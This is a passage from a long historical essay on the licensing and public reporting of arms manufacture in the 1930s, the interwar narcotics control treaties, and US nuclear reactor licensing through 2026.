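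Referring questions to experts worked best when governments already agreed on the purpose of a list or figure. The experts could distinguish a bomber from an airliner, but they could not settle how much France and Britain should know about each other's bombers.

### The disputes of 1935

The committee finished its first reading on 13 April 1935 and printed competing versions of the text side by side. The delegates agreed on government licensing of private makers, some international publicity, and a permanent commission to receive the returns. The main text followed the American draft, and the other versions differed on the following points.

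| Issue | Main text | Britain, Italy and Japan | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| State factories | Would need a government authorisation | Italy and Japan opposed this, Britain did not | Agreed |
| Orders | Report most of them within 15 days | No reports of orders | Agreed, plus notice before production of the most important arms |
| Finished arms | Yearly returns | Quarterly totals by value | Agreed, plus yearly spending |
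| Inspection | Normally a visit to each country every year | Written or spoken explanations only | Agreed, plus resident agents and checks during production |

State factories were the least divisive of these issues. Nearly everyone now accepted that if a rule covered only private firms, a government could avoid it by moving production into its own arsenals. Japan still refused to treat state and private factories equally.

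Delegates disagreed more about publishing orders. France wanted them published mainly because an order gives warning of a weapon months before it exists. Aubert wanted countries to learn of their neighbours' plans in time to react. According to the League of Nations minutes, Stevenson, the British delegate, replied that buyers often did not go through with orders, so figures for completed production were more accurate. The Italian delegate feared that rivals would use the information for espionage and unfair competition. He also thought that countries without factories would be vulnerable in a crisis, and might build up stocks or start making their own arms.

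Britain's alternative would have given some warning, because governments would also have announced how much they meant to spend each year. But a quarterly total for guns, for example, would have arrived after the guns were made and would not have shown how many there were. The Soviet delegate objected that values meant little while currencies and prices were so unstable.

Belgium, Sweden, Switzerland and Czechoslovakia would have reported orders if the treaty protected their firms from unfair competition. Czechoslovakia suggested that the Commission keep the lists of orders confidential unless the government concerned agreed to publish them. That would have helped firms worried about their competitors, but it could not have kept military secrets from the other governments in the treaty, because each was to have a representative on the Commission.

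Governments disagreed most about inspection. Britain had said more than a year earlier that it would accept permanent supervision, including local visits, under a treaty that limited armaments. The 1935 text set no such limits, so Stevenson asked what inspectors would have to examine besides documents. If a return looked wrong, he said, the Commission could question the government and publish the result. Italy, Japan and Poland backed him. The Poverty Bay Herald's *Traffic in Arms* (1935) reports that Lord Stanhope, a British minister, had claimed in February that export licensing like Britain's would remove most of the evils of the arms trade if every country adopted it.

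Stevenson had a point, because a government that had not agreed to any limit could not violate one. But it could still lie about how much it was making, and the Commission would have had trouble discovering the lie by questioning that government.

The main text did not solve that problem either, because it went a long way to protect secrets. Inspectors could question people under oath, read relevant documents and examine finished weapons. They could not look into technical designs, materials, production processes, costs, profits, credit or plans to expand a factory, or examine arms already delivered to the armed forces. They would have had to examine a weapon between the end of the production line and its delivery, an interval that Aubert called "often fleeting". They could not have found out how fast the factory was working, or whether it was making more than had been ordered. France and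 Czechoslovakia wanted inspectors to see weapons during manufacture. Only a fairly small part of the protected information was a trade secret in the ordinary sense. A factory's expansion plans, for instance, would matter far more to a neighbouring country's general staff than to a competitor.

The treaty also had an escape clause. A government could suspend parts of the treaty, after explaining why, if it thought a change in circumstances threatened its national security. A separate article suspended some of the rules for countries at war. The United States rejected the escape clause. France warned that once fighting began anywhere, one country after another might suspend the rules until the whole treaty became useless. If so, the reports would have stopped when other governments most needed them.

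Stevenson urged the others to accept the simpler British plan, which he believed every country could accept, because a partial agreement was better than none. Aubert had already said that the plan would not prevent surprises, and the Soviet delegate saw no value in regulating manufacture unless governments also limited their armaments. Poland would have preferred to nationalise private arms factories, but it supported Britain because it thought no treaty could succeed if the major arms-producing countries objected. Poland was probably right, since those countries had each made ratification conditional on the others ratifying in 1922, and they had even less reason to trust one another in 1935. Germany had brought back conscription that March, while the committee was sitting, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles.

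The April text bound no government. The delegates hoped to hold a second reading when the political situation improved. Henderson, who had presided over the conference since it opened, died that October, and the second reading never took place. Licensing arms makers was therefore left to individual governments. Sweden had already passed its own law in preparation for the treaty.

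## What did national laws make arms firms disclose?

The United States passed its own law in August 1935, four and a half months after the Geneva committee printed its competing drafts. By then a Senate committee had spent almost a year questioning American arms companies and reading their letters.

### The Nye Committee

Senator Gerald Nye chaired the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry, which opened its hearings in September 1934. It could put witnesses under oath and compel firms to hand over letters, so it could look for evidence of practices that the League had only listed as complaints. According to the committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936), almost every American company it investigated had at times won business through favours and commissions that amounted to bribing foreign officials or their friends.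 Company heads sometimes did not know about this, and their agents were often matching their European competitors.

Agents also profited from rivalry between neighbours. A Boeing agent who had sold ten aeroplanes to the breakaway government in Canton wrote that the deal was "quite a stimulant" to sales to the recognised Chinese government in Nanking. Electric Boat, an American company, supplied submarines to Peru, while the British firm Vickers-Armstrong supplied Chile. After the US State Department helped the two countries restore diplomatic relations, an Electric Boat executive complained to his counterpart at Vickers about the department's "pernicious activities". In the United States, the president of a Maine shipyard asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a discredited war-scare story about Japan while Congress was considering a $617 million naval bill.

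The committee also found price-fixing agreements between American firms and their foreign partners. Company documents now supported several of the charges on the League's 1921 list. Some of these documents may be unreliable, because agents writing to head office had reason to exaggerate their influence. The committee also withheld the names of some agents and countries for fear of causing political upheavals abroad. It did not find that arms makers alone had started any war.

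The inquiry also reflected badly on government officials. The War Department encouraged firms to sell modern weapons abroad so that they would still be in business when the next war came, and it considered this more important than keeping the designs secret.

All the members agreed on these findings but split over government ownership. Four of the seven, including Nye, wanted the government to own enough plants to build its own warships and make its own guns, armour plate and powder. The other three preferred strict control of private firms. The army already made its own rifles and field artillery, and the navy built half its battleships, so the majority wanted to extend an existing practice. But government plants that supplied only the American forces would not have stopped private firms from bribing officials in South America.

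### Registration under the Neutrality Act

Correspondence in the US State Department's *Cooperation with the Senate Committee Investigating the Munitions Industry* shows that the department and the committee had worked together on legislation. The resulting law mainly kept American arms away from countries at war, but it also set up a permanent system for peacetime.

The US *Neutrality Act* (1935) required anyone in the business of making, exporting or importing arms to register with the Secretary of State. A firm gave its name and places of business, listed the kinds of arms it dealt in, and paid $500 for a certificate that lasted five years. In 1937 Congress cut the fee to $100 for firms with sales under $50,000 in the previous year, and refunded $400 to those that had already paid. The League of Nations' *National Supervision of the Manufacture of and Trade in Arms* (1938) contains the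 amended text.

Registered firms also had to keep permanent records, open to inspection, but only of arms that they imported, exported or made for export. A company that sold all its rifles to the US Army had to register but did not have to keep these records. The government could not buy arms from an unregistered firm, which gave even firms with no foreign customers a reason to register. Even so, the Nye Committee noted that some companies had failed to do so.

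Firms needed no licence to make arms, but they needed one for each shipment into or out of the country. The State Department had to grant it to any registered firm unless the shipment would break a law or a treaty. The 1935 embargo applied only to wars between states, so it did not cover the Spanish Civil War. In January 1937 the department announced that it was "obliged" to license $4.5 million of war supplies for the port of Valencia, which the Spanish government held, according to *United States and the Spanish Civil War*, a note in the *American Journal of International Law*. The 1937 amendments let the President impose embargoes in civil wars as well.

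The State Department also used the register to identify firms it wanted to persuade. In July 1938 Green (1938), who ran the department's arms office, wrote to 148 registered makers and exporters of aircraft and parts to explain that the government opposed sales that would help countries to bomb civilians. The department tried persuasion because it could not refuse a licence on that ground.

The Act put a National Munitions Control Board of five cabinet secretaries formally in charge of the system, though the Board had to meet only once a year. Its annual report to Congress had to list every registered firm and give full information about the licences issued. Anyone could buy a copy. The first report (National Munitions Control Board, 1937) had 82 pages and cost 15 cents, and the report for 1939 (National Munitions Control Board, 1940) had 133 pages and cost 20 cents.

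The public could therefore learn who was in the trade and what they had permission to ship, but these reports did not show what a firm had made for the American forces. In November 1937 the US government told the League that its laws would let it comply with practically all of the 1935 Geneva draft. This was an overstatement, because the draft's main text called for manufacturing licences and prompt reports of orders, and the Act required neither. The Act's records also did little about the abuses that Nye's committee had found. The State Department told firms to record the amount, value and destination of their exports but did not ask for the commissions they paid to agents, so a firm could bribe a foreign minister without falsifying its records.

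### The British Royal Commission

The American hearings embarrassed Vickers and other British firms, and the press coverage increased the pressure for an inquiry in Britain. In February 1935 the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, announced a Royal Commission on the Private Manufacture of and Trading in Arms. The government asked it whether Britain, alone or with other countries, should ban the private arms business and set up a state monopoly, how to reduce the "kinds of objections" mentioned in the League Covenant, and whether export controls needed changing. According to Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial*, a campaign group's history of the inquiry, more than fifty organisations, together representing over two million people, wrote in to support a ban.

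The Commission reported in 1936 that the charges against British firms were few and the evidence "scanty". It did not believe that the firms bribed British officials, and it was not persuaded that they had stirred up war scares. But it had no power to compel witnesses or put them on oath, and it did not look for evidence of bribery abroad. Nye's strongest evidence had come from letters about foreign sales that the companies were unlikely to volunteer, so the Commission's findings in the British firms' favour are much weaker evidence of their innocence than they seem. The chairman of Imperial Chemical Industries, which had sold chemicals to both Japan and China during their conflict, told the Commission he had no objection to selling to both sides. One commissioner later wrote that he had taken the scandals less seriously until he heard the defence.

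All the commissioners nevertheless rejected a state monopoly. They argued that if every country nationalised its arms industry, governments would still want to profit from sales abroad, and the money would go to taxpayers instead of shareholders. Countries without factories, which were the main worry at Geneva, would still need arms. The commissioners therefore did not expect a worldwide monopoly to reduce the supply of arms or make peace more likely.

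The main objection to a British state monopoly on arms manufacture was that civilian orders keep private plant and workers ready for a war. If the state kept enough plant for a major war, most of it would stand idle in peacetime and become obsolete. The commissioners thought that Britain would need both state and private factories in a war, and that private firms would not be ready unless they had already made some arms.

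They did want much tighter control. The government replied in May 1937, in a statement that the League of Nations reprinted.

| The Commission's proposal | The government's reply |
|---|---|
| A minister with power over arms supply, costs and foreign orders | Refused, since existing committees could coordinate supply |
| State factories able to make some arms of every type | Would consider each case |
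| Limits on arms firms' profits | Agreed, but relied on its existing checks on contracts |
| Ministerial approval before officers join arms firms | Left for wider study |
| Export licences only for sales that are positively desirable | Refused |
| A separate licence for every export | Accepted for military aircraft, bayonets, swords and lances |
| An import licence from the buying government, with a promise not to re-export | Refused until other supplier countries agreed to require one |
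| An end to private exports of surplus arms | Refused, though such sales would not be regular practice |

The deepest dispute was over export licences. Officials asked whether there was any objection to a sale, while the Commission wanted them to ask whether the sale was a good idea. The government answered that this would send orders to foreign competitors and cause quarrels with the countries it turned down. It also said that Britain's peacetime forces were too small to keep its arms factories going without export orders. The commissioners had already heard this argument from officials and were not convinced that foreign orders mattered so much. The US War Department encouraged sales abroad for the same reason, which may explain why neither government wanted a licensing system that often blocked sales.

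The Cabinet Secretary, Sir Maurice Hankey, drafted the government's reply to the report after giving evidence in favour of private firms, so its impartiality is doubtful. The published statement quotes the main recommendations that conflicted with government policy and argues against them at length, although Arming All Sides says that Hankey's draft left out all of them. The government later changed its mind on at least one, the appointment of a supply minister, and created a Ministry of Supply in 1939.

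Most of these proposals concerned what officials could control, and none would have made firms publish more. The Commission did support the American draft at Geneva as a basis for an agreement, but the government saw no use in reopening the subject while rearmament continued.

### Licences in France, Sweden and elsewhere

Britain and the United States were unusual in not requiring a general licence to make arms. The League of Nations' *National Control of the Manufacture of and Trade in Arms* (1938) compared the laws of fourteen countries, nine of which licensed at least some arms manufacture. Belgium, Britain and the United States mostly asked makers to declare themselves. The Soviet Union owned its whole arms industry, and Norway supervised its makers. The survey covered only the laws, for lack of information about how they worked in practice.

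In Britain, a maker of ordinary rifles registered with the police each year for one pound, recorded each sale within 24 hours, and let the police inspect its stock and register. A maker of machine-guns or gas weapons needed permission from one of the armed services. Tarnside would have needed a full licence under the Explosives Act for its quarry cartridges, so the rules were stricter for a maker of quarry explosives than for a maker of infantry rifles. This makes sense if the law was meant to prevent accidents and crime, which a rifle factory was less likely to cause than an explosives works.

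Warships were the exception because Britain had signed the London Naval Treaty of 1936, which required signatories to exchange details of new ships. A private yard needed an Admiralty licence to build a warship for a foreign navy, and had to supply particulars such as displacement, speed and guns, which the British government passed to the other signatories. An Admiralty overseer also checked the work against the drawings. Officials could refuse a licence only if the treaty required it. The licence served mainly to give other governments information, much as the Geneva draft had intended for all arms. This may have been acceptable for ships because the governments concerned had already agreed on naval limits and because a shipyard's work is hard to hide.

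France went much further with a law passed in August 1936. The government took over twelve factories that made land and naval weapons, and put seventeen aircraft factories into six companies in which it held most of the shares. The firms that stayed private needed a five-year licence, which the government could withdraw. They had to report any order that did not come from the French state and get permission before starting work on it. They also had to keep special accounts of their output and of their spending on publicity and "representation". Those headings would probably have covered payments to newspapers and go-betweens, so French inspectors could look for the abuses that the American records missed, though a dishonest firm could still disguise a bribe.

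Sweden's law of June 1935 kept the industry private. Except for very small makers, only Swedish citizens and companies under Swedish control could hold a licence, and the government could revoke it. Manufacturers had to make sworn declarations about their production, open their accounts to a War Material Inspectorate, admit its officials to their factories and answer questions about their current orders. A levy on their sales paid for the inspectorate. From June 1936 most independent agents who sold war material also needed permission, as Sweden had proposed at Geneva.

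Swedish officials could learn far more about a firm than American officials could, but they could disclose its business affairs only as their duties required. In the United States, the Board had to publish much of the information that firms gave it. An inspector needs a firm's account books to find bribes or secret orders, and the firm will resist opening them if its competitors may read the results. A published list of firms and shipments lets legislators, journalists and foreign governments ask questions, even if officials would prefer not to ask them.

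### Reporting today

In 1954, Congress repealed the law that created the National Munitions Control Board, according to a note in the US Code (2019), but arms makers must still register. The modern rule keeps an exemption from the 1930s for experimental work.

The US government also still reports to Congress on the exports it has licensed, broken down by country and type of weapon. One recent report included about $64.2 billion of defence services, such as training and technical help. These figures show what firms were allowed to export, which can differ widely from what they deliver, partly because most licences for equipment last four years. Britain had raised a similar objection at Geneva to publishing orders. Britain now reports yearly on its own licensing, and *UK Strategic Export Controls 2025* is meant for the public as well as Parliament.

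International reporting began much later than the League had hoped. Since the early 1990s, governments have been able to voluntarily report their imports and exports of major weapons to the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires its members to report their arms imports and exports every year. More than 110 states have joined, but the United States has never ratified it, and many members report late or not at all. Members may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information.

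Neither system requires a government to report what its factories make for its own forces. A country that imports its weapons therefore still reveals more than one that makes its own, which was the French complaint about the 1925 convention.

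## Why did licensing and reporting take hold for narcotic drugs?

Most governments agreed to report how much morphine the factories in their countries made, while governments were failing to agree on reports about rifles. The League of Nations handled both questions at Geneva. Most drug makers were private firms, and doctors needed their morphine and cocaine. Many doctors also prescribed heroin. Governments therefore wanted the factories to keep working, but only to supply medicine and science.

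### From registers to permits

Twelve states signed the first drug treaty at The Hague in January 1912 (English text in *The International Opium Convention, 1912, and Subsequent Relative Papers*, His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1921). Each state had to use its "best endeavours" either to license drug factories or to keep a register of them. Makers and dealers needed a licence or had to declare that they were in the business, and they had to record what they made and sold. A government could therefore comply by registration alone, and no international body checked whether it did. The peace treaties of 1919 brought in more members, because ratifying them counted as ratifying the drug treaty.

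Legal factories went on supplying addicts. Sir Malcolm Delevingne, who represented Britain on the League's Opium Advisory Committee, wrote in a magazine article, *The War on the Drug Traffic* (1933), that Britain alone exported over nine tons of morphine in 1919, more than the whole world outside Russia made in 1931. He also reported League officials' estimate that at least 72 tons of morphine and between six and ten tons of cocaine escaped into the illegal trade from 1925 to 1930. Renborg (1964), a former League official, put the loss at no less than 100 tons of all narcotics from 1925 to 1929. The estimate Delevingne reported is probably safer because he was writing only two years after it was made, but either amount would have met medical needs for several years.

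The Geneva convention of February 1925 (His Majesty's Stationery Office, *International Convention relating to Dangerous Drugs*, 1928) removed the choice between registering and licensing. Members had to license every factory and everyone who made, imported, exported, sold or distributed the drugs. Each shipment across a border also needed permits from the exporting and importing governments.

Suppose a licensed firm in Basel sells five kilograms of morphine to a wholesaler in Copenhagen. The wholesaler gets a certificate from the Danish government approving the purchase, and the firm shows it to the Swiss government, which issues an export permit naming the two companies, the amount and a deadline. One copy travels with the morphine and another goes to the Danish government. When the morphine arrives, Danish officials write the amount received on the permit and send it back. If the permit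 never comes back, or if it records four kilograms instead of five, the Swiss know something has gone wrong.

Britain had developed this method for other purposes during the First World War, and many countries used it for drugs before the treaty made it compulsory, according to *The Evolution of the International Control of Narcotic Drugs* (May, 1950).

The convention came into force in September 1928, and its main weakness soon appeared. Renborg describes how some western European makers moved their whole business to a southern European country, which licensed them without realising the danger and did not control where the drugs went. In the first six months of 1930 the country exported over two tons of morphine and over four tons of heroin, none of which appeared in other countries' lawful import figures. Renborg does not name the country, but his description fits Delevingne's account of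 the factories that traffickers started in Constantinople. The Opium Advisory Committee, whose members represented governments, called the country to a public meeting and condemned its conduct in front of its foreign minister. The government cancelled the licences immediately. The Committee then dealt with two other countries in the same way.

Delevingne thought that such questioning, repeated in public every year, had brought reluctant governments into line. He also reported that British-made drugs almost disappeared from the illegal trade after the Home Office cancelled the licence of one important firm. Delevingne and Renborg had both worked for the system they were praising, but their examples suggest that a government could stop the leaks quickly if it wanted to, since it had only a few factories to deal with.

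### The limit on output

Permits controlled the drug trade, but a licensed firm could still make far more of a drug than medical use required. In 1929, factories made twelve tons more morphine than the world legitimately needed, according to League of Nations figures in *Large World Surplus*, a newspaper report from January 1931.

The Advisory Committee first proposed dividing world production among the countries that already made drugs. Most delegates at a 1931 conference rejected this because it would have given those countries a virtual monopoly. Gaston Bourgois of France and the Japanese delegation then produced a new scheme almost overnight. It limited output according to buyers' needs and did not reserve a share of the market for anyone.

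The rules are in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention for Limiting the Manufacture and Regulating the Distribution of Narcotic Drugs* (1931). By 1 August each government had to estimate how much of each drug its country would need the following year for medicine and science, for conversion into other drugs, and for stocks. The invented figures below show how the limit on manufacture worked for a country that made morphine.

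| Morphine, in kilograms | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Medical and scientific use | 200 | 200 |
| Conversion into other drugs | 300 | 300 |
| Export orders | 150 | 180 |
| Bringing stocks up to the planned level | 20 | 0 |
| Less imports | −30 | −30 |
| Less the previous year's excess | 0 | −50 |
| **Most the country could make** | **640** | **600** |
| Amount it made | 690 | 600 |

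The factories made 50 kilograms too much in the first year, so the country had to make 50 kilograms less in the second, and its government had to explain the excess. A country could win as many export orders as it liked, but no buying country could import more than its own estimates allowed. If governments obeyed the rules and estimated honestly, world output could not go far beyond medical needs, whichever countries did the manufacturing.

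Each government decided how to divide its limit among its firms. Every quarter, each manufacturer had to report how much raw material it had received, how much morphine or cocaine the material could yield, what it had produced and disposed of, and what remained in stock. Officials could then compare the morphine that went into a factory as opium with the morphine that came out. A firm could normally hold no more than six months' supply of raw material. Governments gave the League the names and addresses of licensed firms but sent only a summary of the firms' returns, so firms did not see their competitors' figures.

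Two small international bodies checked the governments. The Supervisory Body, which had four members, examined their estimates for the year ahead. It could ask a government to explain its estimates and could change them with that government's consent. If a country sent no estimates, the Supervisory Body made them itself, even for countries outside the treaty. It had to issue a statement of the estimates for every country by 1 November.

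The Permanent Central Board, created by the 1925 convention, monitored actual drug supplies and use. Its eight members could not hold posts that made them directly dependent on their governments. The Board received trade figures every three months and wider statistics every year. It published an annual statement of what each country had made, used, imported and exported, alongside that country's estimates and any explanations the Board thought worth including. It had to publish in a way that did not help speculators or harm lawful trade.

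The Board could also act on the figures. If a country was becoming a centre of illegal trade, the Board could recommend that others stop exporting drugs there. If a country's imports exceeded its estimates, the Board notified the other members, who had to refuse new exports to that country for the rest of the year. They could make an exception if the country filed a higher estimate or the sick urgently needed the drugs. In 1934 the League's Assembly noted that the Board had already used this power several times in the past year.

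### Where the drugs came from afterwards

Recorded world output of heroin fell from nearly four tons in 1930 to 1.2 tons in 1931 and about 0.6 tons in 1935. By 1931 output of heroin and cocaine was also close to medical use. Delevingne reports that 1.2 tons of heroin were made and about 1.5 tons used, and that 4.6 tons of cocaine were made and about 4.5 tons used.

Most of the fall came before the limit on output took effect. The 1931 convention came into force in July 1933, and its limits applied from January 1934. Licences, shipment permits and public pressure therefore seem to have done the most to end the surplus. The limit probably helped keep output down afterwards.

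The totals come from governments' returns, which were incomplete. The southern European country in Renborg's story exported more heroin in half of 1930 than the recorded world output for the whole year. Egypt's seizure records, which do not depend on the makers' figures, suggest that the illegal supply did shrink, at least there. They show about 10,000 heroin seizures in 1929 and only 377 in 1933.

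Some of the trade moved to illegal makers. Renborg reports that the authorities discovered 54 secret factories around the world between 1929 and 1936, often in or near countries with plenty of opium. Most were small laboratories with simple equipment. Delevingne was already worried in 1933 about secret morphine factories in China. Block (1989), in *European Drug Traffic and Traffickers Between the Wars*, concluded that the League's campaign led organised criminals to take over manufacture for the illegal market. This shift is compatible with the fall in supply, since small laboratories could hardly replace the licensed factories at once. But the count of 54 leaves out any factories the police missed.

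The system also did little to restrain a government that broke the rules itself. According to the US Commissioner of Narcotics, a factory that the Japanese government ran in Seoul made 1,244 kilograms of heroin in 1938, more than the whole world needed for medical use that year. The Board's strongest penalty was to cut off a country's drug imports, which did little harm to a government with its own factory.

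### The comparison with arms

In November 1932 the Spanish delegate to the League of Nations Council proposed telling the Disarmament Conference what the League had learned from controlling drugs. The Secretariat responded the following May with a memorandum, *Analogies between the Problem of the Traffic in Narcotic Drugs* (1933).

League officials thought arms makers could declare their factories and output much as drug makers did. The proposed Permanent Disarmament Commission could receive the figures, as the Central Board did for drugs. The officials expected the arms figures to be more reliable, because drugs are valuable and compact and so easier to smuggle.

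Some thought copying the whole drug-control system for arms made sense only if governments first agreed to limit their arms. Drugs were legal only for medicine and science, so officials could work out how much was too much. Without a disarmament treaty, there was no such figure for rifles, and the most governments could ask for was publicity.

The officials also pointed out that drug manufacture was generally private, while the arms industry was much larger and included state factories. Drugs affected only secondary interests of states, mainly economic ones, but arms involved major political interests. Drug firms had formed a cartel, and sometimes a single firm made the whole supply of a product, so a government could give the cartel one total and let it share out the work. For arms, a government might have to write a quota into each firm's licence.

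The licence would also have to change for arms. The League's model rules for drugs required a thorough inquiry into an applicant's reputation. A licence lasted one calendar year, and the authorities could withdraw it if they could reasonably prove that the holder was trading illegally. A later version suggested requiring licence holders to reduce or stop production when the government told them to. Personal character mattered because a dishonest drug maker could smuggle unnoticed, whereas an arms maker could presumably smuggle only with its own government's help. The officials concluded that for arms it was more important to supervise governments and less important to investigate manufacturers.

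They advised caution about drawing analogies between the two trades and about reading too much into general words in the treaties. "Permits" might suggest that an industry had lost its freedom, and "licences" might suggest a privilege that the state could grant or withdraw as it pleased. The requirements in each clause mattered more than these words. The factories in southern Europe, for example, held licences that controlled almost nothing.

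The officials thought that, leaving politics aside, governments could control arms as strictly as drugs, with some adjustments. But even for drugs, political considerations had determined what governments would accept. Under the 1925 and 1931 conventions, neither international body could question what a government bought for its own purposes. Those purchases were a small part of the drug trade, but governments were the main buyers of arms.

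May, writing in 1950, attributed much of the success of drug control to its gradual growth. Governments usually adopted a measure as a recommendation or in their own practice before a treaty made it binding, and the countries that mattered most to the trade helped to write the rules. The arms negotiators at Geneva, by contrast, were trying to agree on licences, reports of orders and inspection all at once.

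### The system today

The United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs 1961* (1961) replaced most of the earlier treaties and kept their central rule, that drugs are for medical and scientific use only. It created the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which took over the work of the Supervisory Body and the Central Board in 1968. Manufacturers still need a licence, and exports still need permits from the governments of the exporting and importing countries. Governments still send estimates and statistics to the INCB, which publishes them.

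The 1961 convention also covered the plants that the drugs come from. The League's treaties had limited what factories could make, but not how much opium or coca farmers could grow. The Central Board complained in its report on 1950, summarised in UNODC's *Legal Trade in Narcotics in 1950*, that some of the biggest producing countries had never sent it figures. The convention requires a country that allows farmers to grow opium poppies for the drug trade to set up a government agency to license them and buy their crop.

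## How does a full licence work for a nuclear reactor?

American nuclear power began as a state monopoly, whereas the narcotics treaties put conditions on private factories that were already operating. Congress opened the industry to private firms eight years later, in 1954. Since then a company has needed federal permission to build a reactor, run it, make any important change to it and keep running it after its first licence expires.

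### From monopoly to licence

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and made it the owner of the country's fissionable material and the plants that produced it. Reactors produce plutonium, which is fissionable, so no private firm could own one. Companies could work for the AEC as contractors, but most of what they learned stayed secret.

By the early 1950s Britain and the Soviet Union were building power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted American industry to compete. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under an AEC licence and gave them access to much of the secret research. The government owned the fuel until 1964. In 1957 Congress capped reactor owners' liability for accidents, because utilities and their suppliers would not risk unlimited claims. This made lawsuits less of a threat, so safety depended more on the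 licence.

### Getting permission to build

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing from the AEC in 1975. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes its two long-standing licensing routes. On the older route, a company first gets a construction permit and later applies for an operating licence. On the other, a single combined licence covers construction and operation. The NRC added the combined licence in 1989 so that a company could settle safety questions before spending billions on construction.

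TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded, chose the two-step route for a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, that will be cooled by liquid sodium instead of water. The main document in such an application is a safety analysis, in which the company describes the site and the design, lists the accidents the plant must withstand, and argues that people nearby would be safe in each. This analysis can be preliminary at the construction stage. As under Britain's Explosives Act of 1875, the applicant writes the first draft and officials test it.

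According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026), TerraPower applied in March 2024 after years of preliminary talks, and the NRC accepted the application for review in May. The staff put questions to the company and finished their safety evaluation in December 2025, finding no safety reason to refuse the permit. The staff send their evaluation and an environmental impact statement to the commissioners (five when every seat is full), who make the final decision. An outside panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also gives its own opinion. The commissioners approved the permit in March 2026.

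The public can intervene before that decision. Neighbours, states and campaign groups may contest an application if they can show that it affects them and can identify a specific dispute with it, which the NRC calls a contention. Judges from an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board then hear evidence. The NRC must hold a hearing on a construction permit even when nobody objects, which makes the commissioners question their own staff in public. Keith (2026) reports in *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* that the House of Representatives passed a bill in November 2026 that would end this requirement for certain applications.

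Contested hearings used to wait until the staff had finished their technical review and often took years, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Under a rule that took effect in December 2026, a hearing starts as soon as practicable after the judges admit a contention. The NRC expects most cases to take between 11 and 13.5 months, and the simplest under six. The rule leaves the basic test for admitting a contention unchanged, though challengers must now name the legal requirement at issue, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The agency also dropped a plan to make challengers argue the merits before the judges had admitted the contention. But because hearings now start earlier, challengers will often have to make their case before they can read the staff's conclusions.

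Government-owned applicants also need a permit. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which the federal government owns, needed the same type of permit as TerraPower for the small reactor it wants to build at Clinch River.

### Running a reactor under licence

TerraPower must apply again, with a final safety analysis, before it can operate the plant. An operating licence lasts up to 40 years. It includes technical specifications, which set limits on conditions such as temperature and pressure and list the safety equipment that must be working. If the plant does not meet them, the operator must correct the fault within a set time or shut down. The people who operate the controls also need their own licences.

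The NRC typically keeps two resident inspectors at each plant, and others visit during the year. They check that valves close, that pumps run and that the plant could withstand an earthquake or a severe storm, according to a CNN report, *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026). Companies also report performance indicators. If these or the inspectors' findings raise a concern, the NRC inspects the plant in more detail, according to a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

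Under long-standing rules, operators must also notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of lesser events such as an unplanned shutdown. For many events, they must send a written report on the cause within 60 days. The NRC can learn from these reports, as Victorian explosives inspectors could from near misses, and warn other plants with the same equipment.

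A company can make small changes to a plant on its own authority, but raising the reactor's power or altering the technical specifications requires a licence amendment. The NRC can suspend or revoke a licence, or order a shutdown. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on shift, and the reactors stayed shut for about two years.

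Renewals usually add 20 years to a reactor's licence. The NRC approved 18 renewals in the year to May 2026, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). They covered about 17 gigawatts of capacity, far more than the new reactors the NRC approved in 2026 combined. Because the average American plant is about 42 years old, decisions on ageing equipment affect more people today than decisions on new designs.

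Much of this paperwork is public. Anyone can search the NRC's online library or make an appointment to read documents at its reading room near Washington. Its website has sections for inspection reports and for reports of events such as pump failures. Applications appear there too, with trade secrets removed if the company has justified the deletion. The NRC withholds classified information, plans for guarding plants (including how many guards are on duty) and most details of security inspections. The British explosives rules make a similar distinction between public and withheld information.

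### The split of 1974 and the accident at Three Mile Island

The 1954 Act gave the AEC two jobs, encouraging a private nuclear industry and protecting the public from it. By the early 1970s critics thought the first job was weakening the second. In long hearings on emergency cooling systems, engineers from the AEC's own staff and laboratories testified that they doubted the agency's safety rules. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave licensing and inspection to the NRC, and research and promotion to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

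The NRC was four years old when the Three Mile Island accident happened in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The health effects were very minor, but the accident remains the worst commercial nuclear accident in American history.

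The Three Mile Island reactor and its operators were licensed. A presidential commission under John Kemeny investigated why licensing had not prevented the accident. It found that the operators' training had not prepared them for a small leak, because the industry and the NRC had concentrated on equipment and on large pipe breaks. The same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had urged the company to warn its customers, but no clear warning reached the plant.

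The Kemeny commission concluded that the NRC, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not ensure acceptable safety. It also doubted that more regulations would help, since operators and regulators focused on satisfying detailed rules could lose sight of safety. Splitting the AEC had removed the legal conflict of duties, but the NRC had inherited many of the AEC's staff and habits.

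The NRC then set up a separate enforcement office and placed resident inspectors at every plant. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspections the *Los Angeles Times* op-ed praised. These reforms mostly concerned the operation of plants that already had licences.

### What the reviews cost

In recent cases, the time from application to decision has fallen sharply.

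| Reactors | What the decision allows | Time from application |
|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | Building and operating | Nearly four years |
| Kemmerer, Wyoming | Building | 24 months |
| Long Mott, Texas | Building | About 19 months |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | Building | 16 months |

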